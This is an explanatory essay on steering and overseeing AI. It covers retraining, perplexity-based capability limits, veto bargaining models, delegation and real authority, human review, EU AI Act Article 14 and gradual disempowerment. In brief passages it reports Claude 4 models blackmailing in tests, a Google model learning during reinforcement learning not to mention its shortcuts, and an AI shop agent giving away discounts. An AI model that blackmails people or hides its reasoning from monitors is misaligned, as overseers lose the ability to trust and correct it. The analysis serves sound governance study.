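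Developers can retrain software, which seems to free them from having to predict its faults. Nobody could move the roads of Birmingham in six months, but Anthropic changed Claude's behaviour in about that time. It found the blackmail problem in the Claude 4 models of May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, scored zero on the same tests. Change was still fairly easy when the company discovered the fault.

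That worked because the fault showed up quickly and researchers could reproduce it at will. Many of the effects that concerned Collingridge appear slowly and are hard to reproduce. Imagine that children who learn arithmetic from the tutor at ten give up unusually fast on hard problems at sixteen. If the company updates the tutor every two months, it will have released 36 new versions before anyone has the evidence. Nobody will know which version did the harm or whether the current one still does it. Retraining the tutor won't help the sixteen-year-olds, and by then schools may depend on it in ways that make even a known fault hard to remove.

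Each large update also returns the technology to the early stage of the dilemma, when people know little about how it will behave. They can know a good deal about last year's model, but developers are deciding about next year's, which may behave differently. Knowledge of one model is a fair guide to the next if models change slowly. If they change fast, people may face the worst of both stages, because the technology is already part of daily life but nobody has had time to study the current version.

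So retraining eases the dilemma when people can find the fault in tests and the developer still hosts the model. It helps much less with slow effects on people, and not at all with weights the developer has already published.

Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct and choosing technologies that leave people room to change their minds, rather than relying on better forecasting. A developer following this advice would prefer to host a model rather than publish it, and to take several small steps rather than one large one. Proposals to limit how capable AI becomes would apply similar advice to the whole industry.

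### Limits on capability

Shaping an AI system includes deciding how capable it should be, as well as what it is for. A school might prefer a tutor that knows only arithmetic, even if a cleverer one cost the same. In its November essay, OpenAI argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Constantin reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

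A limit needs a unit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at each of N places in the text, then

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N),

and perplexity is e raised to that number, if the logarithms are natural ones. Take a text of only two tokens. If the model gave the first a probability of 1/2 and the second 1/8, its perplexity is 4, which means that it was as uncertain on average as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a ceiling on capability is a floor under perplexity. Engineers also call log-perplexity *pretraining loss*, because they measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

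Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. His own figures support the worry about pace. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025.

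Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, offered to collaborate on shared measures, and called loss an excellent research tool. But he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit: it misses much of what makes models capable, labs could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

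OpenAI's own models illustrate how much the measure can miss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If the labs had agreed in 2023 on a limit just beyond GPT-4, OpenAI could have kept to it and still made most of its progress up to late 2025. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used a small quantity of test text.)

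Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to quantify this. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity still rose over time, at about 52 per cent of the pace of the best such models. If the same held for the leading labs, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to those labs, and under a limit it could easily be too low, since they would put the effort saved on pretraining into other ways of improving their models.

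In principle, a lab could easily game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. By this measure it would be the least capable model in the world, though it might do everything else superbly. Auditors would catch that trick at once, but they would have to read a lab's training code and data to catch subtler ones.

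Comparing labs is also awkward, as Pachocki acknowledged. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each lab measures loss on its own text and in its own units, so people can compare the shapes of the two published curves but not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fix this fairly easily with a shared set of test text.

The incentive towards reinforcement learning is harder to fix. In that stage of training, Google's model learned not to mention its shortcuts. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore shift effort to the stage where a model's behaviour can most easily depart from what its developers decided. Larsen and colleagues add that labs would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them, and that capabilities could jump if someone stole those discoveries or a lab broke the agreement. Larsen and colleagues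 would therefore limit research on such methods as well.

They nevertheless support the proposal, even a simple version in which labs stop lowering perplexity for a few months. A temporary slowdown is worthwhile unless the later jump does more harm than the extra time does good, and labs that had agreed on an imperfect standard could amend it. That seems right, provided people treat the limit as a first attempt. Regulators have already seen one such measure become less useful. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws aimed at the scale of pretraining would miss gains from letting models reason for longer, and the research group Epoch AI lists other sources of capability that thresholds on computing power often leave out.

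OpenAI's essay calls for measuring models "relative to people", and none of these measures does that. A perplexity score ranks a model against other models, and Pachocki concedes that it is some distance from any evaluation people could act on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the labs, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Developers who agreed on a numerical limit would know fairly precisely what they had restricted in training, but much less about which abilities a model within that limit could have.

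For that reason, much depends on which milestone developers must reach before going further. If they measured their ability to monitor a model by how rarely its written reasoning revealed a shortcut, Google's accidental penalty would have counted as progress. A better test would give the model chances to cheat in ways the testers could detect without reading its reasoning, then count how many of those cheats a monitor caught.

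## Why a veto gives little power to steer

If developers agreed on such milestones, somebody would have to judge whether a lab had reached them, and that person could say no. A veto lets the judge stop the lab. It can also give the judge influence over what the lab builds, since the lab has to offer something the judge will accept, but how much depends mainly on who writes the proposals and what happens after a refusal. Three small models from control engineering, political science and sociology show this. None of them was about AI, so the AI examples are only illustrations.

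### A machine that people can stop but not steer

Control engineers describe a system by its state, which is a list of numbers, and by a rule for how the state changes at each step. A simple rule is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t),

where x is the state and u is the controller's command. The matrix A determines how the state develops by itself, and B determines what the command does to it.

Żak (2010), in *Controllability and Observability of LTI Systems*, calls such a system *reachable* if the controller can bring it from rest, with every number at zero, to any state. He calls it *controllable* if the controller can bring it to rest from any state. (Usage varies, and NPTEL's *Controllability, Observability and Stability of Discrete Time Systems* lists three definitions of "controllability".) Roughly, reachability is the ability to steer, and controllability in Żak's sense is the ability to stop.

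A system whose state has n numbers is reachable exactly when the matrices B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B, placed side by side, have rank n, which means that their columns point in n independent directions. B shows where a command pushes the state after one step, AB shows where the same command has pushed it after two, and so on.

Żak's example of a system that fails the test has two numbers in its state, with A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and B = [1, 0]. Written out, the rule is

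x₁(t+1) = x₂(t) + u(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0.

Suppose x₁ is the number of jobs an AI agent is doing this hour, x₂ the number waiting for the next hour, and u the number a supervisor adds or, if negative, cancels. If the agent is doing three jobs and seven are waiting, the state is (3, 7). Without any command, it becomes (7, 0) after one hour and (0, 0) after two. If the supervisor cancels the seven waiting jobs, the agent is at rest after one hour. The agent comes to rest within two hours from any starting state.

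Although she can always stop the agent, starting from rest she can only produce states of the form (c, 0). She can give the agent any number of jobs for the coming hour, but she can never create a queue. The test confirms this, because B is (1, 0) and AB is (0, 0), so the rank is 1 instead of 2.

The example works because the agent runs down by itself. Żak shows that stopping and steering coincide when A is nonsingular, meaning that the previous state can be worked out from the present one and the command. They always coincide for linear systems that change continuously. Hogg (2025), in *Advanced Control Systems*, explains that such systems are reversible, so a path to rest, run backwards, is a path from rest. Even then, a controller may be able to bring a system closer and closer to rest without being able to steer all of it, if the part she can't affect dies away by itself.

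So stopping isn't always easier than steering. But switching off a computer is more like the example than like a reversible system. The machine ends up in the same blank state whatever the program was doing, and someone can know how to switch it off without knowing how to make the program do something in particular.

### The developer proposes and the overseer decides

The supervisor could at least choose any number for her command, whereas someone with a veto can only approve or reject a proposal, usually one that someone else wrote.

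Romer and Rosenthal studied this position in local government in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In many American school districts, officials proposed a budget and voters could only accept or reject it. If voters rejected it, a fallback budget fixed by law took effect. Romer and Rosenthal called the officials the "agenda setter" and assumed that the officials wanted to spend as much as possible and knew what voters would accept.

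Suppose an overseer and a developer disagree about how independently an AI system should work, on a scale from 0, where it is switched off, to 10, where nobody checks anything it does. The overseer wants 4 and the developer wants 10. Each prefers outcomes closer to the number they want. The developer makes one proposal, and if the overseer refuses it, the system is switched off and the outcome is 0.

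Shutdown is 4 steps from what she wants, so she will accept anything up to 8, which is also 4 steps away, assuming she accepts when she is indifferent. The developer therefore proposes 8. Her veto has some effect, since without it the developer would have chosen 10, and if she had wanted 3, the developer could have got only 6. But she ends up no better off than if she had shut the system down, and the developer gets all the benefit of reaching agreement. She also never uses her veto, so an observer who sees her approve every proposal might conclude that she and the developer want the same thing.

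In general, if the overseer wants v and refusal leads to an outcome f that is lower than v, the highest level she accepts is 2v − f. With v = 4, her position depends on the fallback outcome like this:

| Where refusal leaves the overseer | Highest level she accepts | What the developer proposes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| −2 | 10 | 10 |
| −3 | 11 | 10 |

The negative numbers stand for a shutdown that has become more harmful because people depend on the system. At −3, shutdown is as bad for her as an outcome 7 steps from what she wants. She would accept anything up to 11, so the developer proposes 10, the same outcome it would have chosen if she had no veto. Clark describes effective veto power as the product of the capacity to intervene and the propensity to use that capacity. The switch still works as well as before, so her capacity is intact, but she no longer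 has any propensity to use it against what the developer wants.

As Romer and Rosenthal put it, "the worse the status quo, the greater this threat". They imagine a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Voters whose old bridge is falling down will approve a more expensive replacement than voters whose bridge is still decent, although the old bridge's condition has no bearing on how big the new one should be. In Oregon, a school district's fallback budget depended on a 1916 figure and was zero in many districts. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that those districts would spend more than otherwise similar ones, but had not yet tested this. In *Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018) derive a related result. When everyone in a group has a veto, the more a member would get if talks failed, the more that member gets from an agreement.

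A regulator who can only shut an AI system down completely may therefore be weaker than one whose refusal leaves last year's approved version running. If that version is at 3 on the scale, the developer can get no more than 5. In the 1970s the US Congress was considering bills to control spending by making programmes justify their budgets from zero every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies, because legislators might approve an inflated budget rather than let a programme they needed lapse. So a hospital that wants its veto to give it more influence might do better to keep an older system and some trained clerks than to buy a faster switch.

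### The power to prevent and the power to initiate

Decisions about AI may also need the agreement of several parties, each of whom can block the others. The sociologist James Coleman showed how to measure their powers in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (Coleman, 1968), better known in its 1971 version. He wanted to separate two things that a single measure of voting power would combine.

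A member's power to prevent action is the share of the vote patterns that lead to action in which that member could stop it by switching to no. The member's power to initiate action is the share of the vote patterns that don't lead to action in which the member could bring it about by switching to yes.

Five members can vote yes or no in 2⁵ = 32 patterns. If action requires all five to agree, only one pattern leads to it, and any member could stop it by switching, so each has a power to prevent of 1. Of the 31 patterns that fail, a given member could change the outcome of only the one in which the other four vote yes, so each has a power to initiate of 1/31. Under majority rule, 16 patterns succeed and 16 fail. A member's vote decides the outcome when the other four split two against two, which can happen in six ways, so both powers are 6/16, or 3/8.

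| Rule | Patterns that lead to action | Each member's power to prevent | Each member's power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five must agree | 1 of 32 | 1 | 1/31 |
| Three of the five must agree | 16 of 32 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Any one can act alone | 31 of 32 | 1/31 | 1 |

*The Use of Coleman's Power Indices* (Leech 2002) gives the fire alarm as an example of the last rule, since anyone can set it off and nobody can easily prevent it. Coleman's own examples included farmers beside a stream. Any one of them can pollute it, but cleaning it up is likely to need a majority. AI companies in a country without regulation are in much the same position, because each can release a model and none can stop the others.

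If five governments had to agree unanimously before anyone could release a powerful model, any one of them could block a release. But if companies were free to release models unless all five agreed to forbid it, any one government could block a ban. Whether a veto makes people safer therefore depends on what happens when the governments don't agree.

Giving everyone a veto also leaves each of them less able to change things. When Britain and the United States were designing the International Monetary Fund in 1943, the Americans, who were to have a third of the votes, wanted major decisions to require four-fifths. John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side, objected that this would limit American power to change things as much as it increased American power to stop them. According to Leech, the Americans kept their veto because they did not trust the new institutions. Leech calculated that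 at the 85 per cent now needed for special decisions, the five largest members have almost no power, except that the United States can block any of these decisions.

Coleman offered his measures as descriptions of what the rules allow, not as predictions of behaviour. They count all 32 patterns equally, although some members usually vote together. They also leave out who decides what the vote is about, which can matter more than the votes. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda.

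### "Not until you show this"

Someone with a real veto can set conditions for approving a proposal, as well as accept or reject it. When President Obama vetoed a bill, he told Congress he would sign it if it came back with his concerns addressed. Similarly, a regulator might tell an AI company that it cannot release a model until it shows that outsiders can't steal the weights. The limits OpenAI proposed in November are also conditions of this kind.

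A conditional veto can give its holder a lot of power to steer. Suppose the overseer in the example announces that she will refuse anything above 4. If the developer believes her, it proposes 4, which it prefers to shutdown, and she gets exactly what she wants.

It is hard to make the developer believe her. If it proposes 7 anyway, approving would leave her 3 steps from what she wants and refusing would leave her 4 steps away, so she would be tempted to give in. Her threat is more credible if a law forbids her to approve anything above 4, or if she deals with many developers and would lose her reputation by giving in to one. It is also more credible when refusing leaves her not much worse off than approving. Refusing 7 leaves her one step worse off if shutdown is at 0, but four steps worse off if shutdown is at −3. A bad fallback therefore weakens a conditional veto as well as a simple one.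 If the developer could release the system in another country without her approval, her threat might have no effect at all.

She also has to be able to tell whether the developer has met her condition. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) gives an example in which an overseer can't evaluate what she is offered. The proposer privately knows of several workable designs, each of which benefits the proposer by some amount x and the overseer by 2 − x. Because x averages 1, a design picked at random would be good for both on average. But a proposer who expects no scrutiny offers the design with the highest x. Under the paper's assumptions about how x varies, the highest x among three designs averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 ≈ 1.83. With a fourth design, it averages about 2.08. An overseer who can't evaluate any proposal should then refuse them all, because accepting would leave her about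 0.08 worse off on average.

Now suppose there are eight designs and a one in four chance that she can evaluate the one she is offered. The risk of being caught makes the proposer offer something good for both sides about 84 per cent of the time. Yet when she can't evaluate the proposal, she approves it only about 17 per cent of the time, because the proposer would take advantage of her if she approved more often. Her veto protects her, but only about a third of proposals pass, and most of those she blocks are ones she would have wanted.

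Up to a point, both sides gain if the overseer learns to evaluate more proposals, so a developer may have a selfish reason to educate its regulator. She could also insist on seeing several designs and choose among them. Ali, Mihm and Siga find that this can help both sides if she sees a large enough share of the available designs, but that a short list can make agreement less likely than a single proposal.

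### Saying no more than once

An overseer who can't make a binding threat might keep refusing until the developer offers something better. If the developer already knows what she will accept, refusing gains her nothing. *Rethinking Political Bargaining* (Primo, 2002) allowed a single proposer to make any number of proposals and found the same outcome as Romer and Rosenthal. The developer in the example would propose 8 every time, so the overseer would have no reason to expect anything better.

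Refusing can work when the developer doesn't know what the person with the veto wants, because it may take a refusal as a sign that it has asked for too much. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) describes conditions in which the proposer reduces its demands so quickly that the person with the veto gets roughly her ideal outcome, unless her wishes are extreme. This requires both sides to be patient.

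But the proposer can also do well in the same model. Suppose the developer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the overseer wants 6 and a 20 per cent chance that she wants 4. It could propose 8, which either overseer would accept. Instead, it first proposes slightly less than 2 and makes clear that it will insist on 10 if she refuses. An overseer who wants 4 accepts, because for her 10 is worse than shutdown. One who wants 6 refuses, because 10 is closer to 6 than the first proposal is. The developer can infer from a refusal that she wants 6, so it then proposes 10, which she prefers to shutdown. On average it gets nearly 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4, which is better than 8.

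Ali, Kartik and Kleiner think norms may determine which of these patterns prevails. So repeated refusal is a rather uncertain way to steer, although it would probably work better for a regulator that developers expected to keep refusing.

A right to make proposals would help her more reliably. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* (Nunnari, 2021) analyses three players who repeatedly divide a fixed sum, where each division stays in force until they agree on another. One player has a veto. If he sometimes gets to propose, he can eventually get nearly everything, and in laboratory experiments the veto player's share rose gradually. If only the others may propose, he can't improve on his initial share. *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining* (Sethi and Verriest, 2025) shows that the first result has limits, because patient players who start with large shares can protect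 each other from him. The comparison suggests that a regulator who can write a safety standard has much more shaping power than one who can only reject what companies submit, although companies and regulators are not dividing a fixed sum.

### When avoiding disaster is enough

Some overseers don't need to steer. If the overseer in the example cared only that the system stayed below 9, she would be as happy with 8 as with 4, and it wouldn't matter to her that the developer wrote the proposals.

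*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) describes 12 games in which GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, played participants with conflicting interests. Majority voting produced 15 harmful deals. Requiring all three votes would have blocked every one of them, if the offers and votes had stayed the same. But when the players actually needed unanimity, they rarely voted on the available compromise. The player who set the agenda put it to a final vote in only 2 of 24 runs, and the others suggested it in none of their 24 counteroffers. The numbers are small and come from one model, but they fit the expectation that a veto can block bad deals without producing good ones.

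A veto can prevent a disaster only if whoever plans the dangerous step needs the overseer's approval, and she recognises the danger in the proposal. A veto also can't make anyone build what safety requires. A regulator can refuse to approve a model that would help people make a dangerous virus, but she can't use that power to get a vaccine developed.

Refusal must also be safe. If switching a system off would be a disaster too, an overseer who wanted only to avoid disaster might reasonably approve a system she thought dangerous.

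## How control weakens through delegation and dependence

Organisations usually put an overseer in a position where she can't safely refuse by handing over one task at a time, each for a good reason. Few intend that result. The hospital that bought the supply agent wanted more control over its supplies, with fuller shelves and less waste, but two years later its manager may feel that she has lost some control.

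People often adopt a technology to improve their control over a task, then fear that it will take control away from them. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci named this pattern in *The Control Paradox* (2020). He also finds it in politics, where voters hand power to representatives in order to be governed better and then feel powerless.

### Delegating control and losing it

Di Nucci (2016) thinks the fear of losing control through delegation usually rests on a mistake about what control is. In *Are drones out of control?*, he describes his own bicycle, which he had locked in the courtyard while he wrote. The lock guarded it better than he could have by watching it, and he had the day free for other work. He concludes that delegating control to a person or a machine normally increases it.

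The argument depends on a distinction in *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio, 2014) between control, a capacity, and controlling, an activity. A guard who watches a bank's front door all night while thieves dig in from below is controlling the bank without having control of it. When a university department installs automatic lights in its corridor, nobody there works the switch any more, but the staff still have control of the lights. They may also have better control of their electricity use than when they kept forgetting to turn the lights off.

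On this account, the lights stay under the department's control because the staff, who voted for automatic lights at one meeting, can reverse the decision at the next. If the university's administrators had imposed the lights, the staff would have no control over them, even if they liked them. A vote may not be enough to control more dangerous machines. A leader who approved the use of autonomous drones may be responsible for what they do, but Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio deny that she controls them if she cannot shut them down. They also prefer direct control where a routine might work against a person's own goals, or where outsiders could take it over.

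Other people use the words differently. After an experimental self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, many spoke of drivers "handing over control", which Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, describes as losing control by giving it away. The two usages are compatible if we specify what the person controls. The driver gives up control of the steering but, if the car is good, gains a more reliable way of getting home.

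The bicycle is an easy case, however, because its owner knows what a lock does, keeps the key, and could go back to watching the bicycle tomorrow. The hospital's manager also has the right to reverse her decision, but that right is much less useful to her because she can't predict the agent and may no longer have clerks to go back to.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have a model of how one party can keep the right to decide while another makes the decisions. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. In the model, a principal, such as a manager, has formal authority over an agent, such as a subordinate. They can choose among several projects that look the same until somebody investigates, and some are bad enough that neither would choose blindly.

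The principal has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. If she is informed, she picks the project that suits her best. If only he is informed, he proposes the one that suits him best, and she approves it because, under the model's assumptions, it is worth something to her too and she knows of no better one. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The agent therefore makes the decision with probability (1 − E)e.

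Suppose the hospital now requires its manager to approve every contract with a supplier. She has enough information to choose the supplier herself in one case out of twenty, and the AI agent has enough in nine out of ten, so E = 0.05 and e = 0.9. She decides in 5 per cent of cases. The agent decides when she can't and it can, which is 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5 per cent of cases, and nobody decides in the remaining 9.5 per cent. The agent therefore chooses the supplier in about 94 per cent of the contracts the hospital signs, although the manager approves all of them.

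She is sensible to approve them. B is the value to her of her own favourite choice, and αB is the average value to her of the agent's favourite, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests match. Her expected result, leaving aside the time she spends, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. If α is 0.9, this is about 0.82B, compared with 0.05B if she had to manage alone. So far the model supports Di Nucci, since she gets far more of what she wants by letting the agent decide.

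It also explains why she will check less as the agent gets better. If she finds the answer herself she gets B, and if she doesn't she can expect eαB from the agent, so the benefit of being informed is (1 − αe)B. With a mediocre agent, where e and α are both 0.5, that is 0.75B. With a better agent, where both are 0.9, it is 0.19B, about a quarter as much. She therefore spends her time on other things and E falls, even though she keeps all her rights and the agent has done nothing wrong.

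A principal also checks less when she has more subordinates or when decisions are urgent, and an agent that works faster than she can read creates both problems at once. The cost of reversal matters too. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who lets the agent go ahead and reviews his choice afterwards. She overrules him only if she gains more than the reversal costs. Suppose that three bad contracts will lose the hospital £10,000, £40,000 and £90,000, and that replacing a supplier costs £30,000 while the old clerks are still there to arrange it. She cancels two of them. Once the clerks have gone and the cost has risen to £100,000, she cancels none. (The same dependence would weaken her veto if she had to bargain with the vendor.)

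A supervisor who approves a long run of proposals may still have real authority. She may be well informed and choose to step in only when something important is at stake, which Aghion and Tirole distinguish from rubber-stamping. Counting her refusals is also an imperfect measure, because a subordinate who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. A better test would be to plant mistakes and see whether she catches them, as can be done with an AI monitor.

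The model doesn't fit AI perfectly, because it assumes that the agent's favourite project never harms the principal. If some proposals could be disastrous, an uninformed supervisor may do better to refuse a proposal until she has evidence that rules disaster out. Aghion and Tirole note that a principal can use formal authority in this way if she can verify the evidence. In their model, managers also have a reason to leave subordinates alone, since people who expect to be overruled put less effort into finding good projects. An AI agent probably wouldn't reduce its effort for that reason, so a company loses less by checking an agent's work than by checking an employee's.

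### Whether human review changes outcomes

Engineers worried about supervisors of this kind long before modern AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate the parts of a job that they can, and leave the operator to watch for rare failures and take over when one happens. But people are bad at watching a process that almost never fails, and the skills they need for taking over fade without practice. Gaube and colleagues note that researchers have studied such problems for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. In 2022 Ben Green examined policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies require, so the policies may lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms.

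John McDermid, an engineer, writes in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) that an overseer's knowledge should come from outside the system. A judge who receives a recommended sentence can compare it with case law. An overseer whose only information comes from the system may end up clicking "OK" each time. If the hospital's manager relies on the agent's summaries, her real E is probably lower than she thinks.

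Experiments give the worry some support. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which seeing a model's score before deciding made people's decisions no more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the score. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people who made judgments with help from an AI that was usually but not always right, and stresses how hard it is to make such help useful.

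The evidence from courts is more mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, finds that recommendations had only a modest effect on people's predictions in laboratory studies, and cites several studies in which people often overrode the AI. It is unclear whether these overrides improved decisions, since the review also mentions longer sentences for black convicts, which may mean that bias influenced some of the overrides.

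Suppose an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a reviewer overrides it in 15, correcting 5 mistakes and replacing 10 right answers with wrong ones. She has real authority over the outcome, but her overrides reduce the number of right answers from 90 to 85.

*Man and machine* also reports a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, in which algorithmic advice was associated with lower odds of imprisonment (an odds ratio of 0.63) and of reoffending (0.85). If half of the defendants would have gone to prison without the advice, an odds ratio of 0.63 would mean that about 39 per cent did with it. More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The studies also examine only what a tool adds to a judge's decisions. To learn what a judge's review adds to a tool, researchers would have to compare the tool's decisions with and without that review.

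In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for a semester. The tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used. Each had to read and comment on at least five anonymised conversations a week, which makes at least 480 between them in twelve weeks. The comments changed the assistant only once, because the lecturer wanted to check their quality before they affected students.

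The tutors found the work repetitive and doubted that it made any difference. Faas and colleagues then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read, which made the task more interesting, and a way to share examples, which made it more sociable. The tutors still doubted that their work mattered. Eight tutors are too few to generalise from, and the study measured their experience rather than the quality of the assistant's answers. Still, their doubt seems reasonable, because they were allowed to judge the assistant but had almost no way of seeing their judgements change anything. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for this.

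*Beyond accuracy* (2026), which describes an exploratory experiment with one model and one task, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. Reviewers therefore also depend on whoever decides which outputs to send them. If a program forwards only the cases in which the AI reports low confidence, even competent reviewers will not see the AI's confident mistakes.

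Organisations already know some ways to stop review from becoming a formality. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and give a reason whether they agree or disagree. It also recommends workloads that leave time to think, and audits of a sample of approvals. These measures all take time, and organisations often buy AI to save time.

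### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for signs of trouble, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

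This is far more specific than asking for "a human in the loop", but most of it concerns what overseers are able to do. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to rank 300 job applicants, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The recruiter in charge is trained, knows about automation bias, and can reorder the list or switch the agent off. She reads only the top ten applications. If the agent wrongly ranks a good candidate 180th, her powers don't help him, because she never sees his application. E is zero for 290 of the 300 applicants, yet the company could still show an inspector a document for each requirement.

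The rejected applicant has no part in this arrangement. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that the recruiter's good judgement is not enough, and that the person subject to the decision should be able to understand, question and reshape it.

An inspector might answer that the EU AI Act requires effective oversight, and that a person can't effectively oversee applications she hasn't opened. A court might agree, but officials have been slow to settle what counts as effective oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the technical standard for Article 14 was still a working draft in early 2026, and that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Legislators have since postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse,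 Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

Agents are hard to fit under Article 14 in any case. Some ask for confirmation before every action, but a person who has to approve every step may soon do so by habit, and Faas and colleagues argue that routine approval supplies no oversight. Others run from start to finish alone, so a person may miss harm that builds up slowly. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that when Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop, Claude sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and had lost money by the end of the month. A reviewer looking at any one discount would probably have approved it. An improved version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

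Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act suits systems whose behaviour stays fairly stable, rather than agents meant to work largely without people. Many agents also fall outside Article 14, which covers only systems whose use makes them high-risk. An agent that screens CVs counts as high-risk, but one that handles refunds usually doesn't. Nannini and colleagues read the law strictly and conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy it. If regulators accept that reading, they would have to keep such an agent off the market, even if it were given another supervisor.

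### Institutions that no longer need people

Citizens have formal authority too, since they vote, choose what to buy and decide where to work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that these rights have given people real influence partly because economies, cultures and states could not run without human participation. If AI took over the work, people could keep all their rights and still lose most of their influence. This could happen without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

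For over a century, about 60 per cent of national output in the United States has gone to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyers earn money from their own jobs. If AI does those jobs, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and strikes become less effective.

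If AI tripled an economy's output from 100 to 300 while labour's share fell from 60 to 10 per cent, workers' income would fall from 60 to 30. If the state then took a fifth of the other 270 and gave it to workers, they would have 84. They would be better off than before, but they would have 28 per cent of output instead of 60, and nearly two-thirds of their income would depend on a policy that somebody could change. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people would struggle to meet even basic needs, perhaps because AI systems had outbid them for land and energy.

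Culture has depended on people too. A custom that ruined the community practising it tended to disappear with that community, which put a rough limit on how harmful customs could get. If AIs write, recommend and increasingly read what circulates, that limit might no longer hold, and ideas that are bad for people could thrive. People might still have a lively culture of their own. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of the Indigenous peoples of North America, many of whose artists produce remarkable work while their cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

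States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rulers needed educated workers and motivated armies, so they had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and they may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and used machines to police the streets would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

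A loss in one of these areas would make it harder to resist losses in the others. Voters might try to protect jobs, for example, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend those profits on changing policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. If wages behaved like that, the early evidence would be reassuring even though a collapse was coming.

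### Objections to gradual disempowerment

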